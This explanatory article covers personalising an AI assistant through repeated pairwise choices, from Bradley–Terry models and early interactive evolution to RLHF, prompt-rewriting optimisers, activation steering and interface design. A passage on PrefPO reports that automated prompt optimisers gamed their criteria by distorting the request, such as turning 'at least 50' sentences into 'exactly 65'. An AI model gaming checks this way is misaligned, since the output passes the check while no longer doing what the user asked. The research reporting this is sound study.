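# Tuning an AI assistant to one user's tastes by repeated pairwise choices

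## The procedure and its origins

Tuning an AI assistant by pairwise choices fits it to one person without asking that person to describe what they want. The system offers two versions of the assistant, the user picks the better one, and the system uses that pick to choose the next two. The method draws on an old idea from psychology, that people compare things more reliably than they score them. It also relies on a recent development, that a developer can change a chatbot's behaviour by rewriting a paragraph of instructions.

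Suppose a student wants an AI tutor for a statistics course. She asks what a standard deviation is and sees two replies. Tutor A gives a four-paragraph lesson with a derivation, and Tutor B explains the idea in three sentences. She picks B. In the next round, B is compared with a new Tutor C, which is just as brief but asks her a question before explaining. If she picks C, it replaces B. After ten rounds she may have a tutor she would never have thought to ask for, but it may also have won by luck, and much of the difficulty of the subject lies in telling these outcomes apart.

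Each version on offer is a candidate assistant, and each cycle is a round. A round has four steps:

1. Generate: the system produces candidate assistants that differ in some respect.
2. Show: it puts two of them in front of the user, usually as two answers to the same question.
3. Choose: the user picks one.
4. Update: the system revises its estimate of the user's taste and settles what to make or show next.

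In the student's second round, B was the champion (the candidate the system rated best at that point) and C was the challenger. Some versions of the loop keep no champion and show two new candidates in every round.

Candidates can differ in their weights, their settings or their system prompts. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation piece by piece. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Changing the weights requires further training, which takes more time and computing. Settings include temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message, such as "answer in at most three sentences and avoid jargon". Changing it takes almost no time or computing. A system prompt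 that describes a manner of answering, or the part of one that does, is called a persona. One underlying model with three system prompts could act as all three of the student's tutors.

### From choices to a hidden score

To learn from the student's picks, the system needs some assumption about how picks relate to taste. The usual one is that she attaches a hidden score, a latent utility, to each candidate, and that she picks the higher-scoring candidate more often than not, with some slips. The Bradley–Terry model makes this exact:

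P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

Here u_A and u_B are the latent utilities of the two candidates. If they are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50%. If u_A is higher by 1, the chance is 1/(1 + e^−1), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

When the two candidates' utilities differ by 1, the user picks the worse one about 27 times in 100, so a single choice is weak evidence. Showing her the same pair three times and taking the majority raises the chance of a correct verdict only to 82%, assuming her slips are independent. The formula uses only the difference between the utilities, so adding five to both leaves every prediction unchanged. The system can therefore learn that she likes B more than A, but not whether she likes either of them.

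When there are only a few candidates, the system can search for the utilities, one number per candidate, that make the recorded choices most probable. That doesn't work when the candidates include every system prompt someone might write, so the system fits a reward model, a function that predicts how much the user will like an answer, even one the user has never seen.

### Where the parts came from

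The statistics date from Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone observed that one person who judges the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions will not always prefer the same one. He supposed that the apparent excellence of each specimen fluctuates around a typical value. The share of occasions on which the person prefers one specimen to the other then measures the distance between their typical values. Thurstone wrote that the law "applies fundamentally to the judgments of a single observer". To extend it to a group, he also had to assume that the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens.

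The theory started with a single judge. Thurstone's observer compared every pair often enough to give the proportion of times one item was preferred to the other, but a student choosing a tutor sees most pairs once or never. Any practical method for one user therefore has to use her choices among the candidates she has seen to predict her preferences for similar ones she hasn't.

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the logistic formula to Ernst Zermelo, who proposed it in 1929 for chess competitions. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it again in 1952. Bradley became interested in it through taste testing, where no natural measuring scale exists and judges' senses tire quickly. He reports that in practice it gives nearly the same results as Thurstone's version, which uses the normal curve.

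Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper also contains a small example that bears directly on tuning for one person. Two judges tasted pork roasts from hogs raised on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The numbers of wins were:

| Diet | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Both judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| 3 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

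When the two judges' choices are pooled, the diets look much alike. Diet 1 comes last overall, although it is Judge 2's favourite. Bradley attributes the large effect in the data to disagreement between the judges. Fifteen choices per judge is a small sample, but the example shows that an average can fail to describe either judge's preferences.

The idea of letting a person guide a program's designs by choosing among them has a separate history. For *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the zoologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program that drew insect-like "biomorphs" from a short genetic code. The user picked the most pleasing one, and the program filled the next screen with random mutations of it. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) used the same scheme to produce plant structures, textures and animations. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of the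 field, covers applications to music, industrial design and the fitting of hearing aids.

In its basic form, interactive evolution has no model of the user's taste. It uses each choice only to decide which design will breed. This wastes information, which is a problem because users get tired of choosing.

*Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) combined the two lines of work, and its system is the closest ancestor of the loop. The user is an artist adjusting a renderer, a program that computes what a surface looks like from parameters such as the "Fresnel reflectance coefficient". She can recognize the metal she wants but doesn't know which numbers produce it. The system shows her two images and records her choice. It then re-estimates a function from parameters to utility and works out which untried setting is expected to improve most on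 the best one so far. The aim is to find the setting she likes most, so the system doesn't use her time to map the rest of her preferences.

Brochu and colleagues tested this on five people, who searched for a target among 38 materials. Subjects needed 8.56 clicks on average, compared with 17.87 when the system showed the images it was most uncertain about and 18.40 when it showed a randomised spread of images. However, the target image was on the screen and subjects clicked whichever candidate looked more like it, so the experiment tested the search rather than their taste. The task is harder for someone with no target in mind. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017), González, Dai and colleagues objected that the 2007 rule for picking the next pair is greedy and may stay too close to early favourites.

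A search engine that learns by trying out rankings on its visitors annoys them when the rankings are bad. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) addresses this problem. The name refers to slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler wants to find the best machine while losing as little as possible on the others. In a dueling bandit problem, the only feedback is which of two options won. Yue and Joachims measure the loss as regret, which counts how strongly users would have preferred the best option to the ones they saw.

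Their algorithm keeps a current ranking function and compares it with a variant a short distance away in a random direction. If the variant wins, the current function moves a step towards it. Otherwise, it doesn't change. This is the champion and challenger scheme of the tutoring example. Formulas simulating users made the choices in place of real people, and the synthetic runs went on for as many as 100,000 comparisons. That is more than one person could make, though a search engine can collect that many across its users.

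*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended pairwise choice from settings and rankings to behaviour. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which they preferred. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to predict these preferences using the Bradley–Terry formula. A second network learned to act in ways that earned high predicted reward, and people then compared clips of its new behaviour.

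Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves instead of a written formula for a good backflip. Results were poor when they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. For example, an agent trained this way on Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. These poor results are the best early evidence for asking the user to choose repeatedly instead of giving them one long questionnaire, since as the assistant changes, it starts to do things that the earlier choices didn't cover.

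### Why comparisons and not scores

Each of these systems could have used marks out of ten, but a rater often lacks an absolute sense of how good an answer is. A fair mark depends on what else the assistant could have said and on how capable it is, and the rater usually knows neither. The student might give Tutor B a seven in the first round, when the alternative is a lecture, and a four after she has met better tutors. Scores must also reflect slight improvements, so that the system can keep improving, and stay consistent from one session to the next, two requirements that conflict. A comparison requires less of the rater, who can see the alternative on the screen.

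Brochu and colleagues make a similar point about drift, the tendency of a person's rating scale to shift over time. Christiano and colleagues offer something closer to first-hand evidence. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in the robot tasks.

Christiano and colleagues also ran a version in which a program supplied the feedback. On the simulated robots, training on comparisons worked much better than training on the true scores, while on the Atari games neither was consistently ahead. They attributed the robot result to the widely varying size of the rewards, which makes scores hard for a network to predict. The result probably has little to do with human psychology, so it is a reason to favor comparisons as training data that is separate from the claim that people find them easier.

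Each pairwise comparison carries little information because it records "slightly better" and "far better" the same way. A person's comparisons also may not form a consistent ranking, since someone can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### One user or many

Developers applied the 2017 method to language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model to all their comparisons. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the weights directly to raise the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones. Neither method mathematically requires more than one rater, but changing a model's weights this way generally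 takes many comparisons, so developers pool them across raters and every user gets the resulting model.

Tuning for one user applies the same formula to one person's choices, perhaps a few dozen of them. It usually starts with an assistant that is already broadly agreeable from training on many people's choices. Whether the tuning is worth the effort depends on how much individual tastes differ from the average.

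Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, examined how closely individual users' rankings of language models match the overall ranking. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Of the 13,383 users in the dataset, they kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. These users had asked an average of 59 different questions each. The researchers ranked the models separately for each user and compared each personal ranking with the overall one, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

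They did this with two rating methods. The average correlation was 0.43 under Elo, the chess system that adjusts a rating slightly after every result. Under Bradley–Terry it was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 57% of users had correlations below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for most people.

True agreement between individuals and the crowd is probably well above the reported 0.04. The study covers 20 models, which make 190 possible pairs, and 59 votes give each model only about six appearances. With so few votes, two people with identical tastes would often get quite different rankings. A model that won the only two comparisons it was in would go to the top of a Bradley–Terry ranking, while Elo would raise it only slightly. Sparse data therefore seems a likelier explanation for the gap between the two methods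 than the one Gârbacea and colleagues give, which is that Bradley–Terry picks up individual taste that Elo averages away. Splitting each user's votes in half and checking whether the halves give the same ranking would help separate taste from noise.

There is some evidence that users' preferences really differ. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' personal ratings of the models from the topics they asked about and their writing style. Compared with assuming that everyone matches the average, this cut the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. However, the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose the design of their prediction networks by its performance on the same users, which inflates the measured improvement. Users' ratings may also differ because they ask about different topics. Someone who asks for code and someone who asks for poems could agree about every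 answer and still rank the models differently.

### A consumer version

Midjourney, an image generator, uses pairwise choices in its personalisation feature. A short prompt leaves most of an image undefined. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, the company said its software had been filling those gaps with the combined preferences of its community. The feature instead fills them with the user's own preferences, which it learns from the images the user likes and from their choices between pairs of images.

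Midjourney's personalisation feature was optional when it appeared in June 2024, and users had to rate 200 pairs to switch it on, as VentureBeat reported in *Midjourney v7 launches with voice prompting and faster draft mode*. Version 7, released in April 2025, was the first Midjourney model with personalisation on by default, according to Slashdot's *Midjourney Releases V7, Its First New AI Image Model*. Each profile has a short code that other users can add to a prompt to apply that profile's tastes.

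In *Profiles and Moodboards*, an undated post about a faster version of the system, Midjourney put the minimum at 40 ratings. It said that a profile should be fairly stable by 200 and would still improve noticeably at 2,000. These are the company's round numbers for images, which a person can judge at a glance, whereas two tutors' explanations take longer to read. Midjourney also describes a looser process than the loop in the tutoring example, since the ratings build a profile that shapes later images and no champion is carried from one round to the next.

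Midjourney has since moved away from pairwise choices. Its *Personalization and Web Updates* announced an interface in which users scroll through images and click the ones they like. The company expected this to be faster, more accurate and more fun, and to spare users the anxiety they had felt about comparing images one against one.

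## How candidate assistants are produced

A user can only choose among the assistants the system produces. If no candidate asks the student a question before explaining, she won't find out that she likes this, however many rounds she goes through. Every method of producing candidates has this coverage limit, but different methods miss different kinds of assistants.

A pool of candidates may include none with the quality the user would like best, and changing the generator can help more than enlarging the pool. Suppose a share p of the generator's candidates have that quality. A pool of n independent candidates then includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, this probability is 33% for a pool of 20 and 55% for a pool of 40. If changing the generator raises p to 10%, the probability is 88% for a pool of 20.

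The simplest way to produce candidates is to run one model repeatedly at high temperature. Asked what to cook tonight, the model might give fifteen wordings of the same advice to make pasta. Alternatively, the model can first list interests that someone asking the question might have, such as saving money or eating less meat, and then write one answer for each. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) used each method to fill half of every pool, which they say makes the pool more diverse. Their system, UserAlign, generates its pool (20 answers, for text) before the user's first choice. They name this as a limitation because the user's choices can't influence what the model writes.

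High-temperature sampling has another drawback for tuning an assistant. Both answers come from the same assistant, so the student's choice between them doesn't give the system an instruction or setting to reuse for her next question. If the system instead turns an interest from a list into a persona, it can reuse that persona.

Even candidates written to differ from one another may not vary enough to separate users' tastes. For one of the datasets in *FaST* (2025), GPT-4o wrote four answers to each question, varying their complexity, length and tone, and then simulated the choices of eight users with different profiles. With only four answers to choose from, at least two users had to share a favourite on every question, whether or not it suited them equally well.

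In *Personalized and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) used a model to expand the user's request for an image into a large set of more detailed prompts, and a separate trained selector to pick four of them to turn into images. They expected this to give more variety than asking the model for four prompts directly. They trained only the selector, so the system could not offer a kind of image that the generator never proposed.

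### Personas written in advance or drawn from records

A developer can write a set of personas once and offer it to every user. One tutoring benchmark, for example, has six. The personas differ only in their system prompts. A new user requires no extra work beyond generating the answers, and the developer can test every persona before anyone uses it, which isn't possible when the system writes new ones as it goes.

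The catalogue covers only the combinations of qualities that its author thought of and wrote down. Even four qualities with three levels each give 81 personas, far more than a user could compare pair by pair. A catalogue small enough to go through by hand will therefore be coarse, while a large one, such as the pool of 400 personas in the tuning method ID-TAP, needs a good rule for choosing which pairs to show.

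A language model can also write personas from records of behaviour. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) uses anonymised records of online shoppers to produce profiles with inferred demographics, activity patterns and shopping habits. These profiles stand in for customers when a company compares two variants, so they describe people rather than ways of answering. But the same step could turn a student's old conversations into a pool of candidate tutors. This would require access to her records and one model call per persona.

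In that work, the most active shoppers give the richest profiles but don't represent other shoppers. One person's history probably has a similar problem. If the student has mostly asked for help with homework the night before a deadline, the personas will suit a student in a hurry. Her history also only includes her reactions to assistants she has already used, and a new user has no history.

### Rewriting the system prompt

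A written catalogue stays the same whatever the user chooses. Rewriting methods use the result of each comparison to write new candidates, so the pool can move towards the kind of candidate that wins. PrefPO revises the prompts that lose, while the Prompt Duel Optimizer makes variants of the prompts that win. In both, a language model makes the choices, with no person involved.

Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, start from a prompt and a written statement of the criteria. If there is only one prompt, a language model writes a variant of it. Each round then goes as follows:

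1. The system draws two prompts at random from the pool and generates an output with each.
2. A judge model reads the two outputs and the criteria, picks the better output and explains what the other one lacks. It doesn't see the prompts, so it can't reward a prompt for good intentions.
3. A rewriting model receives the losing prompt and the explanation, and writes a revised version.
4. The revised version joins the pool, and the old prompts stay in it.

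In the main experiments, GPT-4o produced the outputs and GPT-5 did the judging and the rewriting, for 15 rounds.

If a person took over as judge, step 2 would no longer include an explanation. The student's click shows that she prefers Tutor B to Tutor A, but not whether A was too long, too formal or wrong. PrefPO's judge can explain its choices because it has written criteria, but pairwise tuning is meant for users who can't supply those. The student would have to add a comment, or a model would have to guess her reason. The guess matters because the results depend heavily on the rewriting. When Singhal and colleagues started with GPT-4o in both roles, upgrading the rewriting model to GPT-5 improved performance by 11.5%, compared with 6.1% for upgrading the judge.

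The Prompt Duel Optimizer, which Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, introduced, works on a larger scale:

1. A language model writes an initial pool, of 20 prompts in the reasoning experiments, with randomly chosen tips to make them differ.
2. In each round, the system picks two prompts by a rule that favours informative pairs, and runs both on the same inputs.
3. A judge model picks the better output for each input, and the system adds up the wins.
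4. After rounds 10 and 20, the system deletes the ten prompts with the worst records. It replaces them with ten variants of the best ones, made by changing the tone or wording or by adding invented examples.
5. After 30 rounds, it returns the prompt that beats the most others.

At 25 comparisons per round, a full run takes 750 judgments. A model can easily make that many, but it is far too many to ask of a student setting up a tutor.

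Wu and colleagues tested the coverage limit directly by also running the method without step 4, which makes variants of the prompts. Making variants improved accuracy significantly on eight of 16 reasoning tasks and made no significant difference on the others. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 97.9% on a task called Web of Lies, and from 58.5% to 64.7% on one about tracking shuffled objects. The average gain was only 1.8 percentage points, and four of the tasks account for about four-fifths of it. The original 20 prompts were good enough for most tasks but clearly too few for a handful. All of these tasks have right answers, and tastes may vary more than the ways of prompting a model to solve a logic puzzle. If so, a fixed pool would do worse when the goal is to match a user's tastes.

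Nobody seems to have directly compared revising the loser with making variants of the winner. Revising the loser leaves the winner unchanged and makes use of an explanation, if there is one. Making variants of the winner keeps the search close to something the judge already likes, so variants of a candidate that won early by luck can fill much of the pool.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, used a scheme closer to champion and challenger. A language model compares each rewritten prompt with the prompt it came from on three examples, and the rewrite joins the pool if the model judges it to be at least as good. They tried six variants on 20 combinations of model and task. In every combination, the best variant matched or beat a standard method that scores prompts against known answers. Taking the best of six makes the approach look better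 than it is, but the result makes it plausible that relative judgments are enough to guide rewriting.

Singhal and colleagues measured the side effects of repeated rewriting using 148 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. They compared PrefPO with TextGrad, which keeps revising a single prompt in response to written critiques, and with a version of PrefPO whose rewriting model was told to change as little as possible.

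| Method | Length relative to original prompt | Prompts judged to game the criteria | Prompts that passed all 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextGrad | 14.7 times | 86% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 times | 37% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, minimal changes | 2.2 times | 31% | 75.7% |

Gaming here means satisfying the check by distorting the request. In one case, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". A language model identified the gaming, but it also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimiser had changed. The true rates may therefore be lower, but the gap between the methods is too large for false flags to explain. Singhal and colleagues suggest that distortions build up less in PrefPO because it revises only the losing prompt, but they did not test this separately.

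A tuned tutor could go wrong in the same way. If the student keeps picking short answers, a rewriting model might add "never use more than two sentences" to the prompt. She would keep choosing the answers that follow this rule when she asks for simple definitions, but they would be too short when she asks for a proof. The rule would also be harder for her to find and remove in a prompt that has grown to several times its original length.

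### Steering the choice of words

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then choosing one. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, leave the prompt and the weights alone and change how the system makes this choice. They add a small reward model, trained on the user's choices so far, and score each possible next token v as

score(v) = π(v) + ω · r(v)

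Here π(v) is the probability the language model gives to v, r(v) is the predicted reward of the answer so far with v added, and ω sets how much the user's taste counts. T-POP builds one answer greedily, always taking the token with the highest score. It builds the other with a bonus for uncertainty:

score(v) = π(v) + ω · r(v) + ω · ν · u(v)

The term u(v) is large when v would make the second answer differ from the greedy one in a way that the reward model has learned little about from earlier pairs, and ν sets the term's weight. The experiments used ω = 1 and ν = 0.5.

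For example, the student's answer could begin with "The", "Imagine" or "Suppose", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and predicted rewards of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. "The" is the most probable, but adding the rewards gives totals of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, so the greedy answer begins with "Imagine". For the other answer, "Imagine" gets no bonus because it would repeat the greedy choice. If u is 0.8 for "Suppose" and 0.2 for "The", their totals rise to 0.8 and 0.7, so the second answer begins with "Suppose". Once both answers are complete, the student picks one, and the system retrains the reward model on all her choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.

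In these experiments, GPT-4o simulated a user and was instructed to favour creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. Qu and colleagues tested three language models of 7 to 8 billion weights and scored the results with a separate reward model. T-POP's scores averaged 14.7% above those of Amulet, the next-best method. But on Llama-3.1-8B the two were practically level, at 0.535 and 0.5325, and Amulet did better on the creative and uplifting preferences.

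According to Pădurean and colleagues, Amulet takes the user's preference as text, while T-POP must infer it from choices. That makes T-POP's results more impressive as inference, but the comparison also shows how easy the simulated users were to satisfy in other ways. In a test with the "concise" preference on Llama-3.1-8B, the unguided model scored 0.39. T-POP reached 0.56 after five choices, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at the end of training, while Amulet scored 0.67 with no choices at all. T-POP would be most useful to people who can't state their taste in one word, since others can simply say what they want, and GPT-4o following a one-word instruction is a poor model of such people. Qu and colleagues also tested blends such as "creative and concise", where T-POP averaged 0.559 and Amulet 0.556.

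The uncertainty bonus seems to produce more useful candidates than random sampling. After 20 rounds, T-POP scored 0.64 with the bonus. It scored 0.57 when Qu and colleagues replaced the bonus with high-temperature sampling, and 0.51 when they sampled answers at random from the language model. Random sampling often produces answers that differ in ways unrelated to the user's taste, and the system learns little from a choice between them.

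T-POP took about 23 seconds per query, twice as long as Amulet, and it needs access to the model's token probabilities at every step. It also considers only the 40 most likely next tokens for each answer. Widening this to 80 lowered the score, because unlikely tokens made the text less coherent. Raising ω above 1 also made the answers worse, because predicted reward began to override the language model's probabilities, which favor text that reads well. The method can therefore only shift an answer among things the model was already fairly likely to write. It also doesn't give the user a persona to read or edit, because what it has learned about her taste is stored in the reward model's parameters.

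### Changing activations and weights

Other methods make candidates by changing the model's internal computation. As a language model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Activation steering multiplies another list, the steering vector, by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activations at a chosen layer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes the usual way to find such a vector, in which the developer runs the model on pairs of inputs, only one of which shows a behaviour, and averages the differences between their activations. To find a vector for brevity, the developer could ask the model each of many questions twice, once with instructions to be brief and once with instructions to be thorough. Strengths of −1, 0, 1 and 2 would then give four candidate tutors without any training.

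*Steerable Chatbots* (2025) uses vectors for preference dimensions that the designers fixed in advance. The same vectors serve every user, so a new user needs no history. Like a catalogue of written entries, this method limits users to the dimensions its designers chose, though it also lets them pick points between entries.

Developers can also learn the vector from preferences. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) starts from dialogues with human tutors. Its training method makes the model more likely to produce what a particular tutor said and less likely to produce an average tutor's reply. The method learns one direction shared by all tutors and a separate strength for each. This needs little data per tutor, but it places all the tutors on a single line. If that line runs from terse to talkative, the method can't distinguish a warm tutor from a stern one who talks just as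 much.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) comes closer to tuning by repeated choices, since it keeps updating its vectors on the user's device as the user accepts or rejects answers. It keeps a separate vector for each of several preference dimensions, so its adjustments aren't confined to a single line. It counts ignored answers as rejected, although a user may ignore an answer for reasons unrelated to taste.

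Strong steering damages the text. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tried strengths from −20 to 20 and found a stable range of only −2 to 2. Steering vectors also don't always transfer to new situations. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* notes that early ones, built from hand-written prompts or multiple-choice answers, transferred poorly to free writing. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for geometric signs that a vector will be unreliable. Steering is thus an easy way to produce candidates, but someone has to check that each one behaves as labeled.

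An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains without changing the original model. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) avoids a separate training run for each user by training a second network, a hypernetwork, which converts a text profile of the user into an adapter in one step. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compares this approach with training an adapter for each user and with using one adapter for everybody. A tuning loop could get two candidates by giving the hypernetwork two versions of the student's profile. But the hypernetwork learns from earlier users, so it will probably serve her badly if her taste is unlike any of theirs.

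Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, build each user's assistant as a weighted average of adapters trained in advance. They trained 16 to 29 adapters per task, each to do well on one measure of quality. The weights start out equal, and the system then estimates them from the user's pairwise choices. Because no weight can be negative, the average stays within the range of the original adapters and can't push away from a quality the user dislikes. A rival method that allows negative weights usually gave more popular results, but it also combined the adapters by a different calculation, so the comparison doesn't show how much the wider range helped.

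Language models played the users in these experiments, each following a description of a persona, and the same models then judged the finished assistants. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which they preferred the personal mix, after 100 choices per persona:

| Personal mix compared with | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal mix of all adapters | 92% | 77% | 64% |
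| Equal mix plus a system prompt inferred from the choices | 74% | 48% | 44% |
| Separate training for each persona | 38% | 8% | 36% |

The personal mix was better than the equal mix after only ten choices. With 100 choices, it did slightly worse on captions and stories than a system prompt that a language model wrote after reading the same choices, and the prompt needs no personal set of weights. With 500 choices, the personal mix did better than the prompt on all three tasks. The models had only 2 to 4 billion weights, and larger ones may follow a system prompt more faithfully.

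After 100 choices, separate training by direct preference optimisation beat the personal mix on all three tasks, and by a wide margin for captions. But it is harder to use in a loop, because the system would have to retrain before showing a new pair that reflected the latest choice.

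## What the user is shown and asked

In the tutoring example, the student chooses between tutors after reading one answer from each, which is only a sample of how that tutor behaves. Tutor A may go on too long about definitions and still be better at guiding her through a proof. If she has only asked what a standard deviation is, the system can't learn from her choice which tutor is better at proofs.

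Suppose tutor A would give the user the better answer on 60% of the requests she will make this term, and she always recognises the better answer. If she compares the tutors on 11 of these requests, drawn at random, and the system chooses the tutor she prefers more often, it will choose A about 75% of the time. Reaching 90% takes about 41 requests.

The user may also pick the wrong answer by mistake, which adds to this sampling error. If she does so one time in ten, A's chance falls to 58% with one comparison and 71% with 11. Showing her the same two answers again can correct a mistake, but it gives no information about her other requests. Using a new request in every round reduces both kinds of error.

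Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 in latent utility, whether the student wavers between two nearly equal tutors or tutor A is clearly better at proofs and tutor B at definitions. In the first case it hardly matters which tutor she ends up with, but in the second she would do best with one that handles proofs like A and definitions like B. The system can distinguish these cases only if it records the request along with each choice.

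### Which requests to use

People who try out AI models informally, which is known as vibe-testing, tend to use tasks from their own work. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical, and 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. Nearly three-quarters typically try tasks from their own workflow, and about two-thirds compare the outputs of different models. Only 39% run the same prompt again to see whether the answer changes, so most seem to judge a model on one sample per prompt. About half improvise their tests each time. The qualities they most often look for are correctness (92%), clarity (59%), fit with their workflow (41%) and tone (33%).

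Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public model comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They concluded that people personalise both the requests they try and the criteria they judge by.

To see whether this can change the winner, they took short Python exercises and had language models, GPT-5.1 among them, rewrite each one as four invented users might put it. Three language models, given a description of the user, then compared the answers of GPT-5.1 with those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. The judges were these two competitors themselves and a third model, Qwen3-14B. If only one answer passed the exercise's tests, it won. Otherwise, the judges compared the answers on qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted by what that user cared about. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won:

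| User | Original exercise | Neutral rewording | Rewritten as the user would ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

On the original exercises, GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote more like a tutor, which suited the beginner. The beginner's version of an exercise includes a request for explanations in plain language, which GPT-5.1 then provides. Part of the swing therefore comes from requests that state the user's taste outright. The effect also depends on the models. For two Qwen3 models, the beginner's result was 54% with either wording.

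The language models' judgments are less well supported for the rewritten exercises. Six graduate students agreed with the models on 89% of the comparisons they checked that used the original wording. Agreement was lower for the rewritten exercises, but that sample had only eight comparisons, and Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

For the student, this is a reason to tune on questions she has asked, in her own words. With textbook questions, the system may use up rounds teaching the tutor to give worked examples, which she always asks for anyway.

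### Answers, conversations and finished tasks

Some qualities don't show in a single answer. Tutor C asks the student a question before explaining, so its first reply may look like a failure to answer. Any value the question has appears only after she responds and C uses her response. A single reply also can't show how well a tutor remembers what she said earlier or judges when to leave a topic.

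Whole conversations would bring these qualities out, but a student who spends ten minutes with each tutor takes twenty minutes to make one choice. The two conversations also stop being comparable after the first reply, because her next message depends on what the tutor wrote. If she takes the same topic to both, the second tutor is teaching a student who has already had a lesson on it. Giving the tutors different topics avoids this, but then one of them may win because it had the easier topic.

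Judging the tutors by a finished task would come closer still to what she wants. She could work through an exercise after each lesson and see which tutor had prepared her better. But the result comes late, and it also depends on the exercise and how tired she is. A reasonable compromise would be to narrow the field with single answers and hold short conversations only with the last two or three candidates.

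### Presenting the pair

The student isn't shown which candidate wrote which answer, because a label such as "your current tutor" or "new version" might lead her to choose an answer for being familiar or new. If every round repeats the same question, she will recognise the champion's answer even without a label, which is another reason to change the question.

The system should also put each answer on the left or right at random. Suppose that when the user can't tell two answers apart, she picks the left one 60% of the time. A champion that always appears on the left would then beat an equally good challenger in 60% of rounds, and the system would treat her habit as a taste. With random placement, the champion wins 50% of these rounds, and her habit only adds noise. Itzhak and colleagues had their language-model judges make every comparison in both orders, but a person would have to read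 everything twice, so random placement is more practical for a tuning loop.

If the user finds two answers equally good but must pick one, her choice is effectively random, and the system records it as a preference. A tie button prevents this. "I don't know" means something else, for example that she followed neither explanation. The system could also offer "both are bad", because a choice between two answers doesn't show whether either is good.

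### Six ways of asking

Ou, Mayer and colleagues at LMU Munich and the University of Bayreuth compared several of these designs in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They wrote the paper in 2022 and published it in 2026, so the model used in its text task is much weaker than a current assistant. But it is one of the few studies to cover a full tuning loop with real people.

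Each participant used one of six interfaces:

1. A slider to rate a single option.
2. A choice between two options, with ties allowed.
3. A separate slider for each of several options.
4. A ranking of several options, without ties.
5. A ranking of several options, with ties allowed.
6. A ranking with ties and distances, in which the user places each option on a labelled scale that runs from "terrible" to "excellent".

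All six also had an "I don't know" option and a way to say that the result was good enough.

Half the participants tuned summaries of three news articles, and the other half tuned the colours of three photos. Four settings controlled the summaries, including length and temperature, and five controlled the photos, including brightness and contrast. In the first four rounds, the system tried settings spread across the whole range. From the fifth round, it chose new settings based on the participant's earlier answers. Participants could stop once they were satisfied, and the system stopped them after 20 rounds. The analysis covers 360 people, 30 for each combination of interface and task.

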